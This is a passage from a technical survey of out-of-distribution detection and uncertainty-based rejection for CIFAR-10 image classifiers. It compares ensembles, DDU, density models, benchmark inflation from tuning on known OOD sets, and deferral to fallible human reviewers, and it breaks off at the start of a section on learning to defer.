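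The epistemic score here was expected regret. The sampled networks assign the same label to most CIFAR-10 photographs, including many they misclassify, so these images all tie at a regret of 0. Mutual information avoids most ties. When Paplhám and colleagues used it as the epistemic score and measured logarithmic loss, the ensemble scored 0.50 with mutual information and 0.46 with total uncertainty. A system that must reject both house numbers and misclassified CIFAR-10 photographs should therefore not rely on expected regret alone.

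The rescaled area also needs careful interpretation. Evidential networks had the best result, 0.19, which shows that their uncertainty scores ranked mistakes well. But their accuracy was 90.3%, and they made more than twice as many mistakes as the ensemble.

In *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation*, Wang and Chau (2026) try to improve this kind of rejection by using disagreement among human annotators. If 70% of annotators call an image a cat, their method accepts every set of probabilities that gives "cat" at least 0.7. One output layer learns from the least favourable of these sets and another from the most favourable, and the distance between the two predictions is the epistemic score. Wang and Chau report a good balance of accuracy, calibration and accuracy after rejection. But the score reflects doubt about the labels of familiar images, and the training set has no labelled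 house numbers, so the gains may not extend to them.

### Pretrained vision models

The networks discussed so far were trained only on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Pretrained models have already been trained on much larger image collections, which may include wolves, buses and house numbers. Images of these things are still OOD for a ten-class task, but they may not be new to the model.

*Scaling Pretrained Representations* tests detectors that use the features of DINOv2, a model trained on images without labels. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set and the ViT-B version of the model, two detectors did worse on SVHN, the "far" set, than on CIFAR-100. A Mahalanobis distance computed without class labels had an AUROC of 95.2% on CIFAR-100 and 82.9% on SVHN, while ReSCOPED scored 89.4% and 69.8%.

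The result also depends on which dataset is treated as familiar. When SVHN was the ID set, the same Mahalanobis detector separated CIFAR-10 images from it with an AUROC that rounded to 100%. This is plausibly because CIFAR-10 photographs vary more than pictures of digits do, so they cover a range of features wide enough to include house numbers, while the range for digits is too narrow to include photographs.

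CLIP, another pretrained model, learned from images paired with text. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses it to compare each image with the names of the known classes and with texts that describe other things. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set and the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, the AUROC was 91.8% on CIFAR-100 and 100.0% on MNIST. Any further improvement in such a detector could therefore be measured on CIFAR-100 but not on MNIST.

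Near-OOD detection also remained difficult for a pretrained model in the opposite direction, from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10. Turkoglu and colleagues fine-tuned DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, on CIFAR-100 for ten epochs and tested OOD detection on CIFAR-10. Using softmax confidence as the score, they measured an AUROC of 76.6% for a single network, 75.0% for Monte Carlo dropout, 79.2% for a deep ensemble of four, 81.6% for their singular value ensemble and 82.8% for LoRA-Ensemble. The last two methods change far fewer weights than the deep ensemble, so they keep more of what the model learned in pretraining. This may explain their higher AUROC, though LoRA-Ensemble was also the most accurate classifier in the comparison.

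### What a result on SVHN can show

The house numbers in SVHN differ from CIFAR-10 photographs both in subject matter and in colour, texture and layout. Zhang and colleagues give both differences as reasons why far-OOD images should be easier to detect. A high score on SVHN therefore does not show which difference the detector responded to. It may have responded to the digits' plain backgrounds and sharp edges, which would not help it flag a photograph of a wolf as unfamiliar.

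Some detectors in the table from *Scaling Pretrained Representations* found nearly all the house numbers in SVHN but did little better than chance on CIFAR-100, which has new classes in similar photographs. LMD, a 2023 method that needs about 10,000 forward passes per image, had an AUROC of 99.2% on SVHN and 60.4% on CIFAR-100. DoSE, from 2021, scored 95.5% and 57.1%.

A poor result on SVHN is more informative than a good one. Anyone can tell house numbers from CIFAR-10 images, so a detector that misses many of them has a serious weakness. WAIC, the natural posterior network and the detectors on DINOv2 features would all have looked better without far-OOD tests. SVHN is still useful for catching gross failures, but CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet is a better guide to how a detector handles new classes.

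Small differences between strong methods on SVHN are less useful for choosing a method. An operator deciding between DDU and an ensemble would learn more from comparing their costs and testing both on images the system is likely to receive.

### Tuning on known OOD sets

SVHN has been a standard test set for years, so researchers can adjust their detectors to it, knowingly or not. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured how much this inflates the results. They split each OOD set in half and compared the usual procedure, which fits a detector on one half and tests it on the other, with a stricter one, which fits the detector on the other OOD sets before testing it on the remaining set.

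The experiments used six architectures trained on CIFAR-100, with three runs each, and eleven public ImageNet models. The table gives the average AUROC in percent. The starting point is a score computed from an image's distances to the class averages, with nothing fitted on out-of-distribution (OOD) images.

| What the researchers fitted on OOD images | CIFAR-100, same OOD set | CIFAR-100, new OOD set | ImageNet, same OOD set | ImageNet, new OOD set |
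|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.8 | 80.8 | 89.1 | 89.1 |
| One constant | 82.3 | 80.8 | 89.9 | 89.4 |
| A linear combination of 13 scores | 85.2 | 80.4 | 92.1 | 90.2 |
| A small neural network on the same 13 scores | 87.6 | 79.8 | 93.4 | 89.8 |
| A linear combination of all features | 94.5 | 74.7 | 98.9 | 91.7 |

On CIFAR-100, the linear combination of all features appeared to gain 13.7 points, but on a new OOD set it did 6.1 points worse than a method with nothing fitted. On ImageNet, only about a quarter of the gain was real.

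The detector has learned to recognise the OOD dataset and does so just as well on new images from it, so testing on those images does not reveal the problem. Suppose that the features of ID and OOD images vary with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and that house numbers are shifted by 3 in a direction that all unfamiliar images share and by 4 in a direction specific to digits. The best linear detector for house numbers combines the two directions and has an AUROC of 99.98%. A detector that uses only the shared direction has an AUROC of 98.3%, so it looks worse on house numbers.

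If the system instead receives pictures of textures, which are shifted by 3 in the shared direction and by 4 in a direction of their own, the shared-direction detector still has an AUROC of 98.3%. The detector fitted to house numbers gives the shared direction a weight of only 0.6, so its separation falls to 1.8 standard deviations and its AUROC to 89.8%.

Lee and Kang found that inflation was much larger when the detector's inputs showed which class an image was close to, and that the number of fitted parameters was not the main cause. For example, if most house numbers happen to land near "truck" and far from "frog", a detector with access to the individual class distances can learn that pattern. Sorting the distances by size removes the class names, which reduced inflation on every model they tested. Fitting on more OOD sets also reduced inflation but did not eliminate it.

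Lee and Kang found no inflation on either benchmark when they followed the common practice of choosing a single constant on the separate validation set that OpenOOD provides. They did not test CIFAR-10 models, so the size of any inflation for those is unknown, but the same mechanism could apply. The safest methods, such as DDU, need no OOD images. Van Amersfoort and colleagues also proposed ways to set DUQ's length scale and penalty weight without them.

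### Corrupted photographs

Mukhoti and colleagues treated CIFAR-10-C as an OOD set, although every image in it still belongs to one of the ten classes, and measured how well each score separated corrupted images from clean ones. They plotted AUROC against corruption severity, averaged over all corruption types, for the same four architectures. DDU detected corrupted images better than the other single-network methods and often about as well as the ensemble. They did not measure how accurate the labels were after rejection.

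Zhang and colleagues take the opposite view of such images. They count a blurry dog as in-distribution and think an ideal system would label it "dog". Their full-spectrum test on ImageNet adds altered images of known classes to the in-distribution set, so a detector loses points for flagging them. All the methods they tried did much worse on this test than on the standard one. Many detectors evidently respond to changes in how an image looks as well as to new classes, which raises their AUROC when CIFAR-10-C images count as out-of-distribution.

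Whether to reject a corrupted image depends on how likely the classifier is to mislabel it. This example uses invented figures for 1,000 images at each of three severity levels, with the same losses as in the first section (1 for a wrong label, 0.2 for an error-free review). The "mistake" detector rejects 70% of wrongly labelled images and 10% of correctly labelled ones. The "corruption" detector uses only image quality, and rejects 20%, 60% and 95% of the images as severity rises.

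| Severity | Accuracy before rejection | Accuracy on accepted images, mistake detector | Accuracy on accepted images, corruption detector | Cost, label all | Cost, review all | Cost, mistake detector | Cost, corruption detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 96% | 90% | 100 | 200 | 62 | 120 |
| 3 | 80% | 92% | 80% | 200 | 200 | 104 | 200 |
| 5 | 55% | 79% | 55% | 450 | 200 | 209 | 213 |

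At severity 1, using the corruption detector is worse than letting the classifier label every image. The detector sends 200 images to reviewers, 180 of which the classifier had labelled correctly. The mistake detector saves money at this level, though it would score poorly on an AUROC test of separating corrupted images from clean ones. It flags 16% of the mildly corrupted images and, if the classifier is 95% accurate on clean images, 13% of the clean ones.

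At severity 5, the classifier is wrong so often that reviewing every image costs less than using either detector. Rejecting an image for heavy corruption is then reasonable, as long as a person can still see what it shows. A useful test would therefore set one threshold on clean images, then report the share of images rejected and the accuracy on accepted images at each severity. An average over all five levels would hide whether rejection helps or harms at each one.

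If a model's confidence falls along with its accuracy on corrupted images, a fixed confidence threshold rejects more of them without a separate detector. Turkoglu and colleagues tested how well confidence matches accuracy on CIFAR-100-C, which applies 19 kinds of corruption at five severities to CIFAR-100. Their singular value ensemble was about as accurate as the other ensembles that share weights, and its confidence matched its accuracy better, especially at high severity, where the match was also better than the deep ensemble's.

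In *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning*, Caprio, Dutta and colleagues (2023) handle shifted data by training several Bayesian networks from different starting assumptions and treating every mixture of their predictions as plausible. The gap between the highest and lowest entropy in this set helps separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. They report that this works better under shift than a single Bayesian network or an ordinary ensemble of them. They compared it only with other Bayesian methods, so their results don't show whether it would beat a score that takes less computation, such as DDU's.

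Zhang and colleagues found that data augmentation, which alters the training images, improved OOD detection in both the standard and the full-spectrum tests. Augmentation can also help the classifier label a blurred image of a truck correctly, which gives the system less reason to send the image to a person.

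## When epistemic uncertainty misses unfamiliar images

Rejecting unfamiliar images by their epistemic uncertainty relies on the model having high epistemic uncertainty about any image unlike its training data. Strong CIFAR-10 ensembles have high epistemic uncertainty about most images of house numbers. But classifier training does not guarantee this, and recent work has found theoretical reasons why it can fail and experimental conditions under which it does.

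### Features a classifier has no reason to learn

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that detectors built on an ordinary classifier measure the wrong thing. Some measure how far an image's features are from those of the training images, and others measure how unsure the classifier is about the label. But an image from a different source can have typical features and a confident label, and an image from the training source can have unusual features and an uncertain label.

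A network that only has to tell cars from trucks needs just enough features to separate those two classes, and a dog may happen to share the ones that indicate a truck. Li and colleagues trained LeNet-5, a small network, on the automobiles and trucks in CIFAR-10 and then tested it on images of dogs. Its confidence on the dogs was nearly the same as on trucks, even for photographs that clearly showed a dog, so no threshold on that confidence could have separated the two groups.

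They also trained a ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks. It labelled 95% of test images correctly but still showed feature collapse, as its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with its features for cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the three known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

Both tests are harder for the detector than the usual CIFAR-10 benchmark. A network trained on all ten classes must tell dogs from cats, deer and horses, so it has to keep more detail than one trained on two or three classes. This may partly explain why the better methods reach an AUROC of about 0.9 on the new classes of CIFAR-100.

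To estimate how much of the error comes from missing features, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both ID and OOD images. Real detectors can't train on the OOD images they will face, so the result served as a stand-in for the best possible feature-based score. The ID images came from ImageNet, and the hardest OOD set, ImageNet-OOD, contained photographs of classes outside ImageNet's thousand. Even with features from DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a very large pretrained model, the AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect. They call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, because a non-linear classifier might separate some of the remaining images.

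A detector can also fail when the features contain the necessary information. Suppose a network has 512 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1 on ID images, and house numbers differ from photographs by 4 in only one of them. A detector that used only that feature would have an AUROC of 0.995. The Mahalanobis distance would have an AUROC of about 0.64, because it adds up the variation in all 512 features, and the variation in the other 511 mostly hides the difference.

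In the ImageNet experiments, keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But finding those directions required the OOD images themselves. The directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals. This is consistent with Lee and Kang's finding that detectors tuned on one OOD set often do poorly on another.

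### Familiar images with uncertain labels

Scores based on the predicted probabilities can also mislead because a classifier can be unsure about a label for reasons unrelated to where the image came from. Many ImageNet photographs have more than one correct label because they show several objects, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse. These photographs are ID by definition, but Li and colleagues found that several common scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

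The opposite error, accepting unfamiliar images, is also common. Researchers tested softmax confidence with 14 ImageNet models and three out-of-distribution (OOD) image sets, using thresholds that accepted 95% of in-distribution images. On average, these thresholds also accepted 66.5% of the OOD images. With the largest DINOv2 model, they still accepted between 45% and 56%, depending on the OOD set. One class of striped textures had confidence scores that looked just like those of ordinary ImageNet photographs.

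One common remedy, outlier exposure, changes the training instead of the score. It trains the classifier to give every class equal probability on a collection of OOD images. In a CIFAR-10 experiment, this improved detection of most sets of new classes, but not of MNIST's handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers used in training. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on shifted images of known classes, including the corrupted photographs of CIFAR-10-C. A system with that tradeoff will defer more images of new classes, such as house numbers, but it will also mislabel more shifted images of known classes, such as blurred trucks, or send more of them to a person.

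The other remedy adds an explicit class for unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network put bottles and cans in "other", but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than cups. The extra class therefore works only when its examples resemble the unfamiliar images the system will receive.

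### What happens with more training data

Epistemic uncertainty leaves out ambiguity in the label, but Li and colleagues object that it measures uncertainty about the model's weights, which shrinks as the training set grows. With unlimited photographs of the ten known classes, the posterior would settle on one setting of the weights and epistemic uncertainty would vanish for every image, including images of house numbers, which would still be out-of-distribution.

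They illustrated this with a last-layer Laplace approximation on fixed ResNet-18 features for airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training images, the posterior narrowed and out-of-distribution detection worsened toward that of a network with a single setting of the weights.

The argument assumes that the training images determine every weight that affects the prediction, but they may not. Suppose the last layer in the earlier SNGP example instead has two features, every training photograph has the values (1, 0), and a house number has the values (0, 1). After 99 training photographs, the uncertainty is 0.01 for another photograph and 1 for the house number. After 9,999, it is 0.0001 for the photograph and still 1 for the house number, because no training image has provided information about the second weight.

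If the photographs also vary slightly in the second feature, with values of 0.1 and −0.1 equally often, they gradually determine that feature's weight too. After 9,999 photographs, the house number's uncertainty is about 0.01. This is still about 50 times the uncertainty of an ordinary photograph, so the house number ranks above the photographs, and operators would only have to lower the threshold to reject it. But if feature collapse gives the house number the values (1, 0), its uncertainty is the same as a photograph's at every training-set size.

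More training data therefore doesn't always ruin detection, although it can. The large CIFAR-10 networks that Fellaji and Pennerath tested got better at detecting house numbers as unfamiliar when trained on more images. The objection's stronger point is that a quantity that depends on the size of the training set cannot be the probability that an image came from another source.

Density can be a useful proxy for novelty without matching it exactly. An operator who expects the unfamiliar images to be house numbers can rely on DDU's good results on them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that existing detectors sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks. Their argument is a reason to treat success on one kind of unfamiliar image as weak evidence about the next kind. Images deliberately altered to mislead a classifier can also receive low uncertainty.

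### House numbers in a weak ensemble

Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026) tested the assumption directly in *Position*. They trained an ensemble of five simple convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and tested it on a mixture of 80% CIFAR-10 photographs and 20% SVHN house numbers. They then split each image's total uncertainty into its aleatoric and epistemic parts.

The house numbers mostly had high total entropy, but many CIFAR-10 photographs had equally high entropy. The house numbers did not have systematically higher epistemic uncertainty than the photographs. When the researchers rejected the most uncertain images first, the epistemic score gave the worst accuracy on the remaining images, behind both the aleatoric score and softmax confidence. Photographs with added Gaussian noise were even harder to separate from clean ones.

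An ensemble is more likely to miss unfamiliar images because its networks confidently agree on a wrong label than because there is a limit on how much a small ensemble can disagree. Aldomà and colleagues describe the first cause and attribute part of the problem to the second. Images that differ greatly in unfamiliarity may receive similar scores near the limit, but typical scores are far below it. In the four-network ensemble of Turkoglu and colleagues, average mutual information on OOD images was only about a quarter of the maximum.

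The networks in this test were only about 68% accurate on CIFAR-10, because the researchers used a simple architecture and did not augment the training images. In a mixture of 8,000 photographs and 2,000 house numbers, such a classifier would mislabel about 2,560 of the photographs, so high uncertainty is reasonable for many familiar images. A classifier with 95.9% accuracy would mislabel only about 330, so far fewer photographs would have uncertainty scores as high as those of the house numbers.

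The results of Mukhoti and colleagues showed that stronger ensembles give most house numbers higher epistemic uncertainty than CIFAR-10 photographs. The failure that Aldomà and colleagues observed therefore does not carry over to well-trained CIFAR-10 ensembles. It could still occur in applications where accuracy is low, such as tasks with few training images or many classes that look alike.

Part of their result does hold for stronger models, since Mukhoti and colleagues also found no benefit from leaving out aleatoric uncertainty.

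### Modelling the images as well as the labels

A classifier estimates the probability of each label for a given image, $p(y \mid x, D)$, and takes the image itself for granted. Aldomà and colleagues propose also modelling how plausible the image is under the training source, which they describe as domain uncertainty. Multiplying the two gives the joint distribution of images and labels:

$$p(x, y \mid D) = p(x \mid D)\; p(y \mid x, D)$$

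Suppose the classifier gives "truck" a probability of 0.94 for both a photo of an ordinary truck and a photo of a house number. If the model of images gives the truck photo a density of 1 on some scale and the house number photo a density of 0.001, multiplying probability by density gives joint values of 0.94 and 0.00094, which a threshold easily separates.

Aldomà and colleagues tested the idea on their mixture of photographs and house numbers. Weighting the predictions by the true input density clearly improved accuracy after rejection. No real system knows the true density, so this result shows how much a perfect model of images could help. An actual model would help less.

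The product also has a disadvantage, which they acknowledge. A smudge that could be a cat or a dog, with a density of 1 and a top probability of 0.5, has a joint value of 0.5. So does an unusual but obvious truck with a density of 0.53 and a top probability of 0.94. An operator who wants to send the two images to different reviewers needs to keep the two factors separate. One option is to filter by density first and run the classifier only on images that pass.

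Estimating the density of images is the greater difficulty. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues found that deep generative models, which learn to model whole images, can assign higher likelihood to OOD images than to images from the training source. Joan Serrà and colleagues later linked this to complexity, with simpler images tending to have higher likelihood. House numbers often have plain backgrounds, which may be why the likelihood-based detector WAIC did so badly on them.

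A more accurate model of the training images would not necessarily solve the problem. Li and colleagues point out that the best detector depends on the density ratio $g(x)$ from the rules for deferral, and the in-distribution density is only the denominator of that ratio.

Their example uses one variable instead of an image. ID and OOD values both follow normal distributions with standard deviation 1, but the ID mean is 0 and the OOD mean is 2. The detector models the ID values with a normal distribution centred at $\mu$ and flags values with low likelihood.

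| Centre of the model, $\mu$ | Fit to the ID data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Exact | 0.855 |
| 1 | Off by 1 | 0.500 |
| −1 | Off by 1 | 0.919 |
| Far below −1 | Very poor | 0.921 |

The exact model does worse than the model centred at −1 because it also flags values far below 0, although nearly all of the OOD values are above 0. The models centred at 1 and −1 fit the ID data equally badly, but the first is useless as a detector and the second is almost as good as possible. If the OOD values had a mean of −2 instead, the model centred at 1 would be the good one, so the ID data alone are not enough to tell which error will help.

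Li and colleagues found similar results with real images. They modelled the features of ImageNet photographs with one Gaussian per class, then gradually replaced the measured covariance with a generic one. This made the fit worse, but detection of ImageNet-OOD improved at every step. A generative model trained on ImageNet detected photographs of plants and animals reasonably well but failed badly on textures.

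The level of detail in the model also matters. Suppose half of the training images are dogs of 1,000 breeds and the other half are cats of 10 breeds, with all breeds of each animal equally common. A model that learns the frequency of each breed gives each dog breed a hundredth of the probability of each cat breed, so every dog looks like an outlier. A coarser model of "dog" and "cat" would be better for a system meant to detect animals other than dogs and cats. Someone therefore has to decide which differences count as unfamiliar before using density to detect them.

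Density models are still worth using when the representation suits the task, as DDU's results on CIFAR-10 show. Li and colleagues recommend estimating the probability that an image comes from a different distribution, and POSCOD's estimate of the density ratio is closer to this.

### Two estimates that rise and fall together

If aleatoric and epistemic scores rank images in the same order, using either one defers the same images at any given coverage, so computing both adds nothing. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested how often this happens by reimplementing nineteen uncertainty methods and evaluating them on thirteen tasks. Twelve of the methods produce a distribution over class probabilities, which allows the usual split of entropy into aleatoric and epistemic parts.

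The rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic parts was at least 0.78 for all twelve on ImageNet and at least 0.93 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10. Aldomà and colleagues found the same pattern in their small ensemble. When they swapped up to half of the cat and dog labels in the training set, average aleatoric uncertainty rose and average epistemic uncertainty stayed about the same, as they should by definition. But images with a higher aleatoric score still tended to have a higher epistemic score.

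Some of this correlation is real, because ambiguous photographs are less common in ImageNet than clear ones. A model has less data to learn about them from, so both uncertainties should be higher. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated this unavoidable correlation on ImageNet by comparing disagreement among human annotators with the models' epistemic uncertainty. It was at most 0.45, well below the measured values, so they concluded that the method of separating the two uncertainties was at fault.

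Paplhám and colleagues reply that the true quantities can be strongly correlated too. They used the human labels in CIFAR-10H to calculate the best predictor's expected loss and the model's regret on each test image. Under logarithmic loss, the correlation between the two was 0.87. One reason is that a network trained on a single label per image can be overconfident about ambiguous images. Suppose it gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 and "dog" 0.01 for an image that half the annotators label "cat" and half label "dog". Its regret is 1.61. For a clear photograph of a cat, the same prediction has a regret of 0.01.

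On CIFAR-10, a correlation of 0.93 between the estimates is therefore not strong evidence that the methods have failed. But this conclusion depends on the loss. When each wrong label counted as a loss of 1, the correlation between the true quantities was only 0.22.

Correlated estimates may not matter for a system that has to reject both the classifier's mistakes and OOD images, since both go to a person. Xia and Bouganis made this point about the combined task, and Mucsányi and colleagues provide some support for it in the case of mistakes. They measured accuracy on ImageNet as each method rejected its most uncertain images. All but one method had an average accuracy above 0.91 over all levels of coverage, and only a few beat a plain network's confidence. Separating the two uncertainties better could therefore have improved these results only slightly.

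The exception was a version of the Mahalanobis distance, which ranked mistakes poorly and was unrelated to annotators' disagreement. But it was the best at detecting the mildly corrupted ImageNet photographs that served as OOD images. Its correlation with a plain network's uncertainty was only 0.15, so Mucsányi and colleagues suggest using the distance for unfamiliarity and the network's uncertainty for ambiguity, much as DDU does. The distance had an unfair advantage in this test because they had fitted it to corruptions of the same severity, and the advantage disappeared at the next severity level.

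### Rankings that change from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet

Mucsányi and colleagues compared their test results on CIFAR-10 with those on ImageNet. On nine of the thirteen tasks, the rank correlation between the methods' orderings on the two datasets was 0.5 or lower. A method that leads on CIFAR-10 may therefore be mediocre on larger photographs with a thousand classes. The networks also differed (Wide-ResNet-28-10 for CIFAR-10 and a pretrained ResNet-50 for ImageNet), so the images may not be the only cause of the low correlations.

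The effect of corruption also differed between datasets. On ImageNet, accuracy fell below 25% at the highest severity, but the uncertainty scores of nearly all methods separated right from wrong labels almost as well as before. On CIFAR-10, this separation worsened as accuracy fell. Someone who tested only CIFAR-10 would conclude that the scores fail under heavy corruption. Mucsányi and colleagues advise testing methods on images from the intended application before choosing one.

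### Good regret estimates and good OOD detectors

Many researchers use OOD detection to test how well a method measures epistemic uncertainty. Paplhám and colleagues argue that the two tasks call for different scores. Common epistemic scores estimate regret, the part of the model's expected loss that a perfect predictor would avoid. The best score for OOD detection is the density ratio, which depends only on where images come from, so changing or removing the classifier's classes would not affect it.

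They compared the two targets using fourteen methods on CIFAR-10. For each CIFAR-10H image, they used the human labels and the model's prediction to calculate the regret under logarithmic loss. They then measured how well each method's epistemic score ranked the images by regret, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is random. The table compares some of these results with the methods' positions in the OOD tests. SWAG samples networks from a Gaussian fitted to weights saved during training.

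| Method | Regret score | Regret rank | Near-OOD rank | Far-OOD rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential network | 0.153 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| SWAG | 0.246 | 2 | 11 | 12 |
| SNGP | 0.370 | 3 | 12 | 11 |
| DDU | 0.438 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 0.478 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Natural posterior network | 1.858 | 14 | 14 | 14 |

Across all fourteen methods, the rank correlation between the regret test and OOD detection was 0.18 for near-OOD images and 0.04 for far-OOD images. The correlations changed with the loss, to 0.34 and 0.22 under the Brier loss, which uses squared differences between probabilities, and to 0.53 and 0.34 when each wrong label counted as 1.

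Random variation in training does not explain the low values, because the regret rankings from different runs had a correlation of 0.93. But with only fourteen methods, a rank correlation would have to exceed about 0.54 to differ clearly from zero. The data are therefore compatible with no relationship or a moderate one, but they rule out the near-perfect agreement expected if the two tests measured the same ability.

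The regret score also leaves out how large the regret is, so the evidential network's first place in the table is not a reason to prefer it. The network ranked its regret best, but without the rescaling, its average regret over all levels of coverage was 0.814, the highest of the fourteen, compared with 0.136 for the deep ensemble.

A low rank in the regret test does not in itself matter for a system that has to find house numbers. The deep ensemble ranked eighth by regret but was one of the two best OOD detectors. However, its OOD result does not prove that it can also identify where more training data would improve its labels.

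### Why the best score can be a weighted sum

The scores described earlier have the form $(1-\lambda)A(x) + \lambda E(x)$, where $A$ is the best possible predictor's expected loss, $E$ is the regret and $\lambda$ lies between 1/2 and 1. Ordinary rejection by expected loss corresponds to $\lambda = 1/2$, and the regret test to $\lambda = 1$.

To prove that the best score always belongs to this family, Paplhám and colleagues treat the limits on expected loss and regret as prices. Suppose the system wants to accept as many images as possible, each accepted image is worth 1, and the limits on total loss and total regret have prices $a$ and $b$ per unit. The expected loss of an image is $A + E$, so accepting it is worthwhile when

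$$a\,(A + E) + b\,E < 1$$

This is the same as $aA + (a+b)E < 1$. Dividing by $2a + b$ makes the weights add up to 1, so the weight on regret is $\lambda = (a+b)/(2a+b)$. This weight is 1/2 when the limit on regret has no effect ($b = 0$) and 1 when only that limit has an effect ($a = 0$). It is never the smaller of the two weights, because regret counts fully towards the expected loss and may also count towards its own limit. A further step extends the result to limits on the averages over accepted images.

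The weights can change which image the system rejects first. Suppose half the annotators label one image a cat and half label it a dog, and the classifier predicts exactly that split. Every annotator labels another image a cat, but the classifier gives "cat" a probability of only 0.55. The table gives the scores under logarithmic loss.

| Image | $A$ | $E$ | Score, $\lambda = 0.5$ | Score, $\lambda = 0.75$ | Score, $\lambda = 1$ |
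|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous, predicted correctly | 0.69 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Clear, predicted poorly | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the system rejects the ambiguous image first. When $\lambda$ is above about 0.54, it rejects the clear image first, because a better model could have labelled it confidently.

The theorem uses the true values of $A$ and $E$, but a real system has only estimates. Paplhám and colleagues measured how far each method fell short of the best possible trade-offs between coverage, loss and regret on CIFAR-10H. A score of 0 matches the best trade-offs, and 1 matches random rejection. The deep ensemble scored 0.262 with the best weighted sum of its two estimates and 0.269 with its aleatoric estimate alone. For the median method, combining the estimates reduced the shortfall by only 6%. The weights were chosen on the test images,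 so the gain in practice would probably be smaller.

This small gain supports the view that many systems can do without separate estimates, at least on CIFAR-10, where the true expected loss and the regret rank images in nearly the same order. Separate estimates may still be useful where the two orders differ.

The weighted sum also applies only to images from the known classes. When the stream includes house numbers, the best score must include the density ratio as an extra term, which no choice of $\lambda$ can provide.

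## What a human reviewer adds

Once a system defers an image, the result depends on a person, who takes time and also makes mistakes. Let $m(x)$ be the classifier's expected loss on image $x$, $h(x)$ the person's expected loss, and $c$ the cost of a review. Deferral helps only when

$$h(x) + c < m(x)$$

Chow's rule applies when the left side is the same for every image. Ruggieri and Pugnana point out that asking a person can carry a penalty even when the person's answer is right. The next table uses invented losses and a review penalty of 0.2.

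| Image and review conditions | Classifier's loss | Person's loss plus review | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear truck | 0.01 | 0.21 | Label |
| Cat-or-dog smudge, person sees the same 32 pixels | 0.50 | 0.70 | Label |
| Same smudge, person sees the original photograph | 0.50 | 0.22 | Defer |
| House number, person can answer "none of these" | 1.00 | 0.22 | Defer |
| House number, person must choose one of ten classes | 1.00 | 1.20 | Neither helps |

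The classifier's loss is the same in both smudge rows and in both house-number rows. The decision changes with the information and answers available to the reviewer, which no uncertainty score measures.

### How accurate people are on CIFAR-10

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) presented CIFAR-10H, the set of human labels for the CIFAR-10 test images, in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*. They paid 2,571 online workers $1.50 each to click one of ten labels for each of 200 images. Sessions averaged 15 minutes, or about four seconds per image.

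Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) report in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* that the workers' average accuracy was 94.9%. The ensemble of five networks that Mukhoti and colleagues trained was 96.6% accurate on the same test images. Sending randomly chosen CIFAR-10 photographs to an average worker instead of the ensemble would therefore increase the expected number of mistakes from 3.4 to 5.1 per hundred images.

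Accuracy also depends on who reviews the images. *CROWDLAB* (2022), which combines labels from several annotators, uses a harder subset of CIFAR-10H whose 511 annotators averaged 90.9% accuracy. A trained reviewer with thirty seconds per image might do better than a hurried worker.

*Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) reports that eight models all agreed on 83.5% of the test images, while the human annotators all agreed on only 35.7%. This comparison makes people look less consistent than they are, because about 51 people labelled each image. If each person had an independent 5.1% chance of error on every image, 51 people would all be right on only 7% of images, and eight people on 66%. The annotators were unanimous on far more than 7%, which suggests that human mistakes cluster on certain images. Many of these mistakes are confusions between cats and dogs or between deer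 and horses.

CIFAR-10H contains no house numbers, so it has no data on how accurately people judge them. But a reviewer only has to see that the picture shows none of the ten classes, and people have their clearest advantage over the classifier at this task.

### A perfect reviewer and a fallible one

Many evaluations assume that reviewers make no mistakes. The effect of this assumption is easy to calculate for the earlier stream of 9,900 photographs and 100 house numbers. The classifier mislabels 495 of the photographs, and each detector defers 95 house numbers and 495 photographs. The table gives the number of wrong final answers, assuming that reviewers recognise every house number.

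| Photographs that the detector defers | No review | Perfect reviewer | Reviewer with 94.9% accuracy on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 495 at random | 595 | 475 | 500 |
| The 495 that the classifier mislabels | 595 | 5 | 30 |

With random deferral, the fallible reviewer makes about 25 mistakes on the photographs, as many as the classifier would have made. The whole improvement from 595 to 500 comes from the 95 house numbers.

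With the better detector, the fallible reviewer appears to correct nearly all of the classifier's mistakes. This result assumes the reviewer is 94.9% accurate, but that figure is an average over easy and hard images, and photographs that a good classifier mislabels are often hard for people too. If the reviewer's accuracy on them were 70%, there would be 154 wrong answers instead of 30. A realistic test therefore needs people to label the deferred images.

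### Learning to defer

A fixed uncertainty threshold takes no account of the reviewer's accuracy. Learning to defer trains the routing rule on records of human decisions, so that it can compare the person with the classifier on each image. Mou and colleagues describe a standard version, which Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag introduced in 2020:

1. Collect training records, each with an image $x$, its correct label $y$ and a person's answer $a$.
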